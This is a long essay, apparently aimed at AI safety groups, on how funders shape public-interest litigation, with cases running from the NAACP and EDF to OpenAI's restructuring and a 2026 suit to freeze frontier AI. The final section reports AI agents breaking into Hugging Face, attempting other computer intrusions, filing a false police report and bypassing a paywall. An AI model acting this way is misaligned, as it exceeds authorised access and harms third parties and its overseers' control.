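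John Fabian Witt, who wrote *The Radical Fund* (2025), once suggested that the NAACP had captured the Fund, not the other way round. In *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)* (2025), he settles on "mutual remaking". Black organizations learned from union organizers, and the unions learned how much white workers' racism held the unions back. Witt also notes that the Fund did not focus on lawsuits. The NAACP's campaign received about 3% of everything the Fund spent, and several directors distrusted courts so much that Baldwin himself opposed the grant.

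Francis seems right that the NAACP would not have drawn up this plan by itself. But the NAACP and the Fund overlapped more than "capture" suggests. Two of the three people on the committee that wrote the plan were Johnson, who led the NAACP, and Ernst, who sat on its legal committee. The 1929 stock market crash also left the Fund unable to pay what it had promised. Witt puts the amount paid at barely $30,000, and Robert Carter, an NAACP lawyer who reviewed Tushnet's book, puts it at about $20,000. The NAACP kept working on schools for decades after the money ran out, so financial pressure cannot fully explain that work.

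A small grant can have lasting effects, though, if it pays for the plan and the first lawyer. The NAACP's grant paid Nathan Margold to write his report. Charles Houston took over the campaign with only $10,000 and concentrated on schools because the money would not cover a second national issue. Nobody can know whether the NAACP would have done more good by keeping lynching as its first priority. Congress did not make lynching a federal crime until 2022.

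A board today should pay most attention to the Fund's 1929 rule change. A funder that answers applications chooses among other people's ideas, while one that designs projects and looks for people to carry them out is setting the agenda, even if it doesn't want to control anyone.

### How "Sue the bastards" left the Environmental Defense Fund

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which later worked with McDonald's on its packaging, began as a much angrier organization. In the 1960s a scientist on Long Island wrote to a newspaper about the spraying of the pesticide DDT on salt marshes. Victor Yannacone, a lawyer who was suing the county's mosquito commission and needed expert witnesses, phoned him that night. Yannacone's battle cry was "Sue the bastards," according to EDF's *DDT Wars and the Birth of EDF*.

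Yannacone didn't need to win in court to get results. The judge in the mosquito case left the question to the state legislature, but the commission, impressed by the scientific testimony, stopped using DDT anyway. Time's *Sue the Bastards* also describes a suit against a Montana paper plant, which installed pollution controls before the case was over because of the publicity.

EDF's trustees and Yannacone parted in 1969, two years after founding the organization. Time reported that he left to concentrate on his own practice. His website, Yannalaw, says the trustees refused in May 1969 to act to protect the Florissant fossil beds in Colorado and released him to do it himself. He took the case they had turned down and won a court order that held off the developers until Congress made the site a national monument that August.

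Neither account blames a funder. The evidence for a funder's role comes from *Sue the Bastards?*, a paper presented in August 2026, which uses the Ford Foundation's grant files to argue that Ford attached coercive conditions to its money and, over about ten years, turned EDF from a confrontational group into a business-oriented one. EDF's later willingness to work with companies fits that argument, but a slow change during the 1970s does not show why Yannacone left in 1969. Ford's main support for EDF appears to have started only after he had gone. The trustees may have wanted to look respectable to foundations, but they may equally have tired of a lawyer who wanted to choose the cases himself.

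### What Ford asked of its lawyers

The Ford Foundation had its own reasons to be careful. In 1969 Congress passed a tax law that put new limits on private foundations, partly out of anger at Ford grants that had helped register Black voters in Cleveland and supported former aides of Robert Kennedy. A year later the foundation was funding young lawyers to sue the government and some of the country's largest companies.

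The Ford Foundation protected itself by surrounding the young lawyers it funded with older ones. It took advice from a panel of former presidents of the American Bar Association, and it expected the firms it supported to have committees of senior lawyers review cases before filing. According to *Public Interest Law* (1976), one firm, the Center for Law and Social Policy, had recruited well-respected trustees with help from the former Supreme Court justice Arthur Goldberg before it got its major grant. The Natural Resources Defense Council was formed partly because Ford encouraged a group of Yale law graduates to join with established New York lawyers.

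On 9 October 1970 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced a sixty-day study of whether groups that sued in the public interest should be tax-exempt, and it stopped approving new ones in the meantime. Most of these groups could not have survived without the exemption, which lets donors deduct their gifts and makes it much easier for foundations to give. Goldsmith's *The IRS Man Cometh* reports that the IRS said donors to groups it had already approved were safe for current work, but it hoped nobody would make major long-term commitments during the study. A group that lost its exemption could appeal to a court, but the appeal could take years, with little money coming in.

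The IRS gave way in about five weeks. Senators objected, and so did Russell Train, President Nixon's chief environmental adviser, and William Ruckelshaus, his choice to run the new Environmental Protection Agency. The guidelines that followed, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter's *IRS Issues New Guidelines Applicable to Public Interest Law Firms* (1971), let the groups keep suing under certain conditions:

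- They had to represent a broad public interest and explain each year how their cases served it.
- They could not use illegal means or try to disrupt the courts.
- They could accept legal fees only under procedures that the IRS approved.
- Their boards could not be under the control of the people who litigated for them, or of any organization that was not itself a charity.

The guidelines also discouraged them from taking disputes in which either side had enough money at stake to hire its own lawyers. The IRS commissioner gave the example of a large company polluting the water of another large company on the same river. A charity should not represent either company, although it could file an amicus brief. The IRS's current version, from 1992, keeps most of these rules. A charity that followed them could hardly represent Hugging Face in a claim for damages against OpenAI, since Hugging Face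 can pay its own lawyers.

### Did the caution cost anything?

The Ford-backed groups don't seem to have been timid in their early cases. *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015), by the historian Paul Sabin, credits them with delaying the Alaska oil pipeline for more than three years, defeating a Disney resort in the Sierra Nevada and helping to drive DDT off the American market. Not all of this was Ford's doing, because the Center for Law and Social Policy won its first pipeline case before Ford's large grant arrived. Still, having a panel of former bar presidents apparently did not stop lawyers from suing over the oil industry's projects.

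The caution probably helped protect the groups too. A tax official would find it much harder to call a group a menace to the courts when its trustees include a former Supreme Court justice. No one knows how much this mattered compared with the support from senators and Nixon's own officials, who may have spoken up mostly because pollution was a popular cause in 1970.

The drawbacks of Ford's conditions are harder to see because they lie in cases that no one proposed. A young lawyer who knew that a former bar president would read the memo may have left out the wilder ideas. Money also went to groups that could produce such memos, and much less went to people like the residents of Love Canal. If *Sue the Bastards?* is right about EDF, the effect built up over years and showed more in the kind of organization EDF became than in the quality of any one case. The conditions seem to have been worth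 accepting in the early 1970s, when one IRS ruling could have closed all the groups at once, but they are harder to defend as a permanent arrangement.

An AI safety group could appoint its own panel of experienced litigators to read each draft complaint and warn it about weak plaintiffs or impossible remedies. Such advice might have saved millions of dollars for the animal groups that sued the Ringling circus. The group, not the funder, would choose the panel and could overrule it.

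### When radicals bring in money for moderates

Funders who fear confrontation sometimes respond to it by giving more money to moderate groups. The sociologist Herbert Haines tested this in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), using figures on the outside income of seven civil rights organizations between 1957 and 1970. Their total outside income rose steeply as protest and then rioting spread in the 1960s, and foundations and companies that had given little before became important donors. Most of the new money went to moderate groups, above all the National Urban League. The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), which took up Black Power in 1966, lost much of their white support.

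Haines concluded that the radical flank effect had mostly helped the moderates. Ford's own giving fits his account. Grants relating to African Americans rose from 2.5% of its domestic program spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center. But Haines relies heavily on timing, and President Johnson and Congress had embraced civil rights by 1965, so a company could give to the Urban League without looking radical. Donors may also have given as much because the movement was succeeding as because they feared its angrier wing.

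The money could also change the groups that took it. Robert Allen argued in 1969 that the Ford Foundation's support for CORE had shifted the group from Black Power to Black capitalism, as Francis notes.

Haines classed the NAACP's legal arm as a moderate group, although its main work was suing. Lawsuits looked orderly compared with sit-ins and riots. In AI safety they still look confrontational, because the other groups write reports and meet with companies. This may be changing, since by 2025 protesters had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices and gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's. If such protests grow, funders who are now alarmed by lawsuits may come to see suing as the respectable option.

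A group that never sues may also gain money and attention from another group's suit, while the group that files pays the legal bills and may lose its donors. A moderate group that privately welcomes a lawsuit could at least avoid criticizing it to funders and lend the plaintiffs an expert if it can.

### Who pays for AI safety

The biggest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It distributes money mainly for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In June 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would stop funding several areas, including wild animal welfare, and would by default not enter new ones. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its yearly grants.

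Moskovitz discussed the decision on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that every unpopular cause he funded took up his attention as well as his money, and gave critics more to attack him with. He declined to list the decisions in detail, saying that would give them more to attack. These statements show a large donor giving up causes he could easily afford, partly because they were uncomfortable to defend.

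They were not about lawsuits, though, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is known to have taken a public position on suing AI developers. There is no public record of any funder blocking an AI lawsuit or withdrawing a grant because of one. That is only slightly reassuring, because a funder can decline to renew a grant without saying why, and a group that never asks for money to sue has no refusal to report. Evidence can also go unused for decades, as White's letters to Ernst did in the archives before Francis, a political scientist, used them to question the official story.

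The funders' financial ties to the companies are better documented. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz later moved a stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle so that any profits would go to charity. That largely removes his personal financial interest, but a foundation that expects to give away money from Anthropic shares would still lose money if a judge stopped Anthropic from training new models. A program officer who believes every dollar the foundation gives will reduce the risk from AI could sincerely conclude that suing Anthropic would do harm by shrinking the foundation's budget.

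Tallinn's record is a reason to doubt that shareholders always protect their investments. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. For years he has also funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development stopped altogether.

Funders' personal ties matter too. When Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that its head, Holden Karnofsky, was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI. The Amodeis went on to run Anthropic. Karnofsky married Daniela, left Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. Open Philanthropy's disclosure was frank, but a group preparing to sue Anthropic might still have found it awkward to describe its plans to Karnofsky's former colleagues. Anthropic's co-founders have also promised to give away 80%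 of their wealth, and many of its early employees have pledged shares to charity, so more AI safety funding could come from people who became rich at a company that a safety group might want to sue.

A funder can also have good reasons to be reluctant. The gun cases showed that one group's lawsuit can harm many others, and a foundation with fifty grantees has more cause to consider that than the group that files. But outsiders can't tell this concern from a wish to protect the funder's shares or friendships, and the funder may not be sure of its own motive either.

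### Where the money for AI lawsuits comes from

The chatbot cases mostly avoid this problem. Edelson, the law firm that represents Adam Raine's parents, normally works for a share of what its clients win, and so does the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Megan Garcia alongside Tech Justice Law. Nonprofits such as the Center for Humane Technology add research and publicity that donors pay for. Law firms take these cases because a jury could award millions of dollars. They would have little reason to take a case that could only win an order to stop training a model, so the suits that come closest to addressing catastrophic risk depend most on donors.

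The founder of LASST, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, has sought donations on Manifund, a site where donors choose among public proposals. US charities have to publish their accounts but usually not their donors' names, so outsiders can see roughly how much a group like LASST raises without knowing where all of it comes from. If LASST wins, it can ask the judge to make OpenAI pay its legal fees under a California law for suits that enforce important public rights. But IRS rules from 1992 let a charity that operates as a public-interest law firm cover at most half its legal costs from fees, averaged over five years, so even a successful one has to keep raising money.

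Donors from the same circle have paid for lawsuits against other companies, and a first defeat apparently did not frighten them away. Legal Impact for Chickens, a nonprofit that sues over cruelty to farmed animals, received early money from the Effective Altruism Animal Welfare Fund. In 2022 it sued on behalf of Costco shareholders, who argued that the company's leaders had allowed illegal neglect of its chickens. A judge dismissed the case in 2023, but later that year Animal Charity Evaluators, which advises many of the same donors, put the group on its list of recommended charities.

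That suggests that effective altruist donors don't object to litigation in general. But no large animal welfare donor made a fortune from Costco's chickens or is likely to know its poultry managers socially. The comparison makes funders' ties to Anthropic look more important and general timidity about courts less important. However, this is only one small organization, and its budget is tiny compared with the cost of a long case against Google.

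### Keeping control of the case

A safety group should agree with its funders on who controls decisions about lawsuits before it has a case in mind and feelings are involved. Its grant agreements can state that the board alone decides whether to sue, whom to sue and when to settle, and that a funder may not withdraw money already promised because of those decisions. Some funders will refuse the last clause, which is useful to know early. A grant paid all at once gives the funder less influence than the same sum paid quarterly.

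Lawyers' professional rules give limited protection against pressure from funders. They generally forbid lawyers to let whoever pays their fees direct their judgment on a client's behalf, so a donor who pays for a whistleblower's case can't tell the whistleblower's lawyer to settle. But when the group itself is the client, these rules don't stop its directors from giving a donor's wishes as much weight as they like.

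Having several funders protects a group less than it seems. If the group from the start of this section replaced its one donor with six who give $200,000 each, and each had a one-in-four chance of leaving after a lawsuit, its expected loss would still be $900,000 over three years. But the risk of a disastrous loss would fall. The group had a 25% chance of losing all the money with one donor, and would have about a 4% chance of losing more than half of it with six who decide separately.

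However, AI safety donors don't decide separately. They read the same forum, know the same people and may hold shares in the same company, so six of them could behave much like one. A group that means to sue needs some money from outside this circle, perhaps from labor unions, consumer or privacy foundations, or a few thousand small donors. Francis's warning applies to unions and consumer groups as much as to Ford, because they have their own priorities and a group that takes their money may end up arguing about jobs or prices.

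Boards should also record conflicts of interest in writing. Before a board votes on a suit, each director and senior employee can disclose any shares, job offers or close relationships that connect them to the defendant or its rivals, and those with a serious conflict can leave the room. Their absence can deprive the board of useful knowledge. Witt explains that the Garland Fund relied on its directors' own expertise, which almost inevitably produced conflicts because they knew most about the projects they were involved in. Similarly, the people who best understand an AI developer have often worked there. A board can still ask them for facts and leave them out of the vote.

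The group should expect its opponent to find these ties. OpenAI has already demanded to know who funds some of its critics. If Anthropic shareholders paid for a suit against OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyers would say that a competitor was behind it, and a judge or reporter might believe them. A group that publishes its large donors beforehand, and explains who decides on its cases, can answer that charge better than one whose donor list first appears in a court filing.

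Last, the group needs enough money to cover a loss. Under California's anti-SLAPP law, a defendant who gets a claim struck out can recover its legal fees from the plaintiff. Suppose the group's lawyers put the chance of that at 10% and the bill at $300,000. The expected cost is only $30,000, but the group will owe either nothing or the whole amount, so it should keep the full $300,000 in reserve or drop the claims that expose it to the risk.

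A group that also does research or runs training programs can put its lawsuits in a separate nonprofit with its own board, bank account and donors. If the two really do run separately, a fee award against the legal nonprofit would not normally come out of the research budget. A nervous funder can also keep paying for the research and leave the lawsuits to donors who want to support them.

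## Using several routes at once: OpenAI's restructuring

Between 2024 and 2026, the dispute over whether a charity would keep control of OpenAI involved nearly every route open to a safety group. A rival billionaire sued, nonprofits filed briefs and wrote to state officials, the company courted some of its critics in private, and two attorneys general negotiated terms. Most of these parties wanted roughly the same thing, so we can compare what each one got.

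### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In its charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to attract investors. The nonprofit kept control through its board, capped investors' profits and reserved any AGI for itself. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) quotes Altman telling Congress in 2023 that this structure kept the company focused on its mission.

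In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a public benefit corporation would run the business. The nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The main reason for the change was financial. Investors who had put in $6.6 billion that October could ask for it back if the company did not convert within two years, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, later got a similar right over $10 billion.

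### Musk's lawsuit and Encode's brief

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million to $44 million, depending on the account. He left its board in 2018 after the other founders refused to let him take control. In 2024 he sued, arguing that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the nonprofit he had funded. By then he owned a competitor, xAI. Late that year he asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the restructuring.

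A judge deciding on an injunction has to consider the public interest, and Encode (2024), a youth-led advocacy group, filed an amicus brief on that point, which LASST helped write. Encode argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a technology that OpenAI itself expected to transform society. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, both prominent AI scientists, issued statements supporting the brief.

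In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk the injunction. Musk had no written agreement restricting his gifts, and she called it a "toss-up" whether they had created a charitable trust, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. But she said that if a trust did exist, she would see nothing unfair in blocking the restructuring until an early trial. She also repeatedly noted that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had the standing that Musk might lack. OpenAI's lawyers now knew that a federal judge took the claim seriously and that two officials could bring it.

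Nobody can tell whether Encode's brief influenced the judge, since Delaware's attorney general had filed one too. A group of former OpenAI employees tried to file a brief a month later, but she refused it because it consisted of factual claims and did not help with the legal questions before her. She had also ruled on the injunction by then.

### Letters to two attorneys general

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review of OpenAI's plans in October 2024 and worked on it with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Delaware law makes her the representative of a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Federal judges won't let a safety group sue on humanity's behalf, but Jennings, an elected official, already had the job of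 representing it.

More than fifty California nonprofits and community groups asked Bonta to act. In April 2025 LASST and others organized a separate coalition, Not For Private Gain, and sent both attorneys general an open letter. More than thirty people signed it, including nine former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune. The signers argued that OpenAI's purpose was to make AGI go well for everyone, whoever built it, and that no sum of money would serve this purpose better than control of a leading AI company. An attorney general can take facts from anyone during an investigation, so former employees could give the attorneys general the facts that the judge had refused.

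On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. SoftBank's finance chief told investors that "nothing has really changed". A week later the coalition explained why he might be right. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its mission against shareholders' profits, and Not For Private Gain (2025) found no reported case of anyone enforcing such a mission in Delaware. The attorneys general could supervise the nonprofit but not the new company. The coalition therefore asked them to require a clause in the company's founding document that put the mission first, and to give the nonprofit the power to fire directors.

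Meanwhile OpenAI emailed critics in the California group, offering a partnership based on trust and shared goals. Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reported that at about the same time, OpenAI's lawyers sent Bonta a thirteen-page letter that mentioned Musk nearly twenty times and suggested that critics were echoing OpenAI's competitors. That summer OpenAI promised $50 million in grants to nonprofits. Many of them surely needed the money, but it gave them no say over the company.

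### What the attorneys general obtained

The two attorneys general announced in October 2025 that they would not object to a revised plan. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts twenty concessions in the agreements and compares the result with what came before.

| | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Agreement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
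| Nonprofit's control | Full management control | The vote of a minority shareholder | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety decisions |
| Attorneys general | Could supervise the whole company through the nonprofit | Could not supervise the company | Can supervise the nonprofit's use of its powers and enforce the agreements |
| Who governs AGI | The nonprofit | The company | The company, subject to the nonprofit's safety powers |
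| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9–19%, with no caps | 26%, plus rights to more shares if the value rises tenfold |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the safety terms. On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission. A committee of the nonprofit's board can require precautions and stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk tests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, cannot be a director of the company. OpenAI must report publicly every year on its progress toward the mission, and senior staff must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter. Either side can take disputes to a San Francisco court, and neither can end the agreement alone.

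Bonta also reserved the right to sue over anything else, and he did so about a year later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The cigarette companies had demanded protection from future lawsuits in return for their concessions, but California gave OpenAI no such protection.

The weakest point is that nearly the same people sit on both boards. The nonprofit's directors can give up the special shares that carry their power over the company, but they must give the state 21 days' notice of changes that weaken those rights. The coalition called the outcome a large improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

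### Musk loses on timing

Musk's case went to trial in April 2026. He sought Altman's removal and up to $134 billion, which he proposed to give to OpenAI's charity. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She said she had been ready to dismiss the claims herself (Fortune, 2026). The jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity (The Decoder, 2026).

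Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and complained that the judge had given people "a free license to loot charities" if they did it quietly. He has a point, because OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages, and a donor who waits to see where the changes lead can run out of time. But his appeal looks difficult, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the date by which he should have noticed the change is mostly a question of fact. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that private individuals are unreliable enforcers of a nonprofit's duties. The attorneys general avoided the timing problem because they acted while OpenAI still needed an answer from them.

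The trial brought out emails, diary entries and embarrassing text messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about the concerns over Altman's truthfulness that preceded his brief removal in 2023. Musk admitted that xAI had partly trained its models on the output of OpenAI's models. But most of this evidence concerned the founders' characters, and the judge kept the dangers of AI largely out of the case.

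Kolter gave the most useful testimony for safety groups. He said his committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, had caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no resistance. Not For Private Gain (2026) used this testimony in a review of how the agreements were working, because OpenAI had published so little about the committee. The coalition could not establish whether the committee had its own staff or had known about the test failures that came before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also had not yet named the second director who was to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and the deadline was a month or two away.

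### Who changed OpenAI's plan?

LASST says the coalition's work "helped convince OpenAI to back off its original restructuring proposal", but there are other good explanations. Jennings's office credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and her review began six months before the coalition's first letter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in discussion with both states. Gonzalez Rogers had also raised the prospect of a trial that autumn, and OpenAI needed to avoid a long delay because investors might reclaim billions of dollars. SoftBank's reaction suggests that OpenAI gave up fairly little by making the concession.

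The coalition published its letter less than three weeks before the reversal. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars doesn't usually restructure that quickly, so the letter probably added pressure to a negotiation that was already going against OpenAI. The company's announcement credited conversations with civic leaders as well as with the two attorneys general, though the mention of civic leaders may have been a courtesy.

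The final terms are better evidence that LASST helped than the May reversal is. In May the coalition asked for a clause in the new company's founding document that put the mission first. OpenAI had not offered one, and in October the attorneys general got one that applies only to safety and security. State lawyers might have thought of it without help, since Delaware had hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. Still, it seems fair to say that LASST helped.

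| Route | What it achieved | What it cost or risked |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's lawsuit | A judge's warning in 2025 and sworn testimony in 2026, but no remedy | Two years of legal fees, and an opening for OpenAI to subpoena critics |
| Encode's brief | An early public case for treating the restructuring as a safety issue | Some weeks of work, then a subpoena |
| Letters to officials | Arguments and wording, some of which resemble the final terms | Little money, but no seat at the negotiations |
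| Attorneys general | Nearly all of the binding terms | A year of official work, with officials choosing what to give up |
| Direct dealings with OpenAI | Grants | The risk of seeming to have accepted the plan |

### Subpoenas for the critics

A party to a lawsuit can use a subpoena to demand documents from people who aren't part of the case. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered one from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, while he was having dinner with his wife. Calvin made the subpoena public that October and said it asked for his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, and for documents about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode was sponsoring.

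Reporters found that at least seven nonprofits had received similar demands, including LASST, the San Francisco Foundation and The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. He said he would gladly have told the company that Musk had given him nothing.

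OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in court, so the company wanted to know who was funding it, and that deputies often deliver subpoenas. The question about funding was reasonable, because OpenAI was countersuing Musk, accusing him of a campaign of harassment, and he had once given $10 million to another of the nonprofits it subpoenaed, the Future of Life Institute. But concern about Musk's funding could not explain why the company needed Calvin's messages to legislators about a bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the episode did not seem great, and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

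Even a group that hands over nothing has to pay a lawyer to object. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover his group because of the subpoena. Being refused insurance can matter more than the legal bill, since a small nonprofit may not dare to publish criticism without it. Whatever OpenAI intended, other groups now had a reason to hesitate before filing a brief.

The story brought Encode more attention than ever, but its founder, Sneha Revanur, chose not to press the fight as far as she could have. She expected to negotiate with OpenAI for years, according to Qureshi (2026), who interviewed her for a podcast. Encode helps write state bills, and a large developer's lobbyists can often weaken or block a bill. A prolonged public fight would have made every later negotiation over a bill's wording harder.

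By holding back, Encode gave up a chance to raise money and to discourage OpenAI from sending such subpoenas. But Calvin had already told the story, which brought OpenAI bad publicity, and Encode kept criticizing developers. A group that never needs to bargain with OpenAI could sensibly have fought harder.

### When a radical flank helps

One group's tactics can spoil another's, so Revanur's motto for uncertain situations, "if you do everything, you will win", is too optimistic. Musk's lawsuit got the nonprofits a sympathetic hearing from a judge, but it also gave OpenAI an excuse to search their files.

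Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the radical flank effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments, one about the animal rights movement and one about the climate movement, with 2,772 people in all. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a radical group that used tactics such as property destruction or violence. The moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison, although their description had not changed. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

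These people reported their attitudes just after reading a description, which is very different from changing a company's plans. A British study by Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) found something similar outside the laboratory. After the disruptive climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway, people who had become more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. Haines's figures on donations to civil rights groups fit this pattern.

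A lawsuit is an orderly tactic even when its demands are extreme, so if the experiments are a guide, suing for a drastic remedy will not by itself make other safety groups look moderate to the public. It affects a company's managers differently, by making it more expensive to refuse a deal.

The contrast also depends on the audience telling the groups apart, which OpenAI's letter about Musk put at risk. Not For Private Gain answered that none of its signers worked for a competitor and that it had taken no competitor's money. Bonta seems to have told the groups apart. In April 2025 his office declined to join Musk's lawsuit, saying it did not see how the suit served the state's interest, but continued its own review.

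### Dividing the work

The OpenAI dispute suggests that a group that depends on a developer's cooperation should leave lawsuits to a separate organization. For example, METR could not do its work while suing Anthropic, while LASST has no privileged access to lose. Allied groups can exchange public documents freely, but should write every email as if OpenAI's lawyers will read it. Lawyers for groups with a shared legal interest can sometimes keep their discussions confidential under a written agreement, but ordinary coalition emails don't have that protection.

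When an official has the power to act, a group will usually get more by helping that official than by suing. The attorneys general had standing, the staff to negotiate, and leverage because OpenAI wanted to close the transaction. The coalition's most valuable contribution was probably specific legal wording that the attorneys general could use. The coalition also had to accept their judgment about what to trade away, including the profit caps. A group that could not accept that would need a legal claim of its own.

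An amicus brief suits a group that has a legal argument the parties are neglecting. A group with facts to share should put them in a letter to an investigator or in the press. Before filing a brief, the group should agree on how to store its messages and ask its insurer about subpoenas, since filing may lead to one.

Insiders need their own protection. According to AIWI, LASST's whistleblower fund can pay for answering a subpoena and for some lawsuits connected with a disclosure, and it can also help a whistleblower's family or a journalist. A campaign group with no insider involved would probably have to find money elsewhere.

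A public records request is cheaper still. Under the California agreement, OpenAI has to give Bonta's office the contract that sets out when the nonprofit's safety committee must approve the company's actions. Neither OpenAI nor the state has published it. A group could ask the state for a copy. If Bonta's office withheld it as confidential, it would usually have to name the legal exemption it relied on. California law would let the group, like any member of the public, challenge that refusal in court.

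## A worked decision: the 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI development

Four nonprofits sued the leading AI developers in San Francisco's state court on 12 November 2026, after facing the same questions as any safety group's board considering a lawsuit. Their case, *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, has only just begun, so a board can study the decision as the plaintiffs faced it, without knowing who will win.

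Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, OpenAI's foundation and SpaceX's AI arm. Public Citizen, the best known of the four, has been suing companies and governments since the 1970s. Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online, and the Alliance for Secure AI warns the public about advanced AI. The fourth plaintiff is the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until early 2026, leads the legal team. In March his new firm sued OpenAI on behalf of a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman who blamed ChatGPT for severe psychiatric harm (Redmond, 2026, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, is working with him. LASST had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack about six weeks before the freeze lawsuit, so Whitmer now has that narrow case and this extremely broad one in the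 same court.

### The incidents and the warnings

The plaintiffs start with the attack on Hugging Face and add four smaller incidents. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners, OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and got into an Australian government health database. Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false report and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. None of the four seems to have done serious damage, but they are the plaintiffs' best facts, because breaking into a computer is already illegal and proving it requires no forecasts.

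These incidents help the plaintiffs much less against Google, Meta and SpaceX. Unless they can show something similar there, their case against those companies depends on what might happen later.

The plaintiffs quote the defendants to prove that future danger. Musk has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". Dario Amodei has said there is about a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said, more mildly, that superhuman AI raised concerns about safety and human control. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

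Judges generally let a plaintiff use a defendant's own statements against it, but some of these quotations are stronger evidence than others. In 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", so OpenAI's lawyers can say that the company never made that statement. Amodei's 25% covers everything that could go badly wrong, whoever builds the AI and whenever it happens. A judge could accept every quotation as sincere and still not know how likely any of these companies' next models is to cause a disaster.

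Anthropic's warning to investors may be the most useful evidence in court. Judges are reluctant to grant an injunction when money could repair the harm, and Anthropic itself has said there might not be enough money.

A warning can also protect the company that gives it. Tobacco companies used the warnings on cigarette packs to argue that smokers had chosen the risk. AI developers would have trouble making that argument against the owner of a hacked computer, who never chose to use their product.

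### The orders the plaintiffs want

The nonprofits want two court orders, according to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt's (2026) newsletter analysis of the 63-page complaint. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their most advanced system on the day of filing. The other would bar AI systems from autonomously carrying out or directing research aimed at building more capable AI.

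The capability limit would be hard to supervise. A new model may be better than the old one at programming but no better at biology, and somebody would have to decide whether that counts as more capable. The companies would also have to tell the court about their unreleased models before anyone could know where the limit was.

The ban on autonomous research is a little easier to check, since a developer's records would probably show which experiments its AI agents started. But it is hard to decide how much a person must do for the research to count as human-directed. An engineer who glances at an AI system's plan and approves it has arguably directed the research, but that level of oversight would not reassure the plaintiffs.

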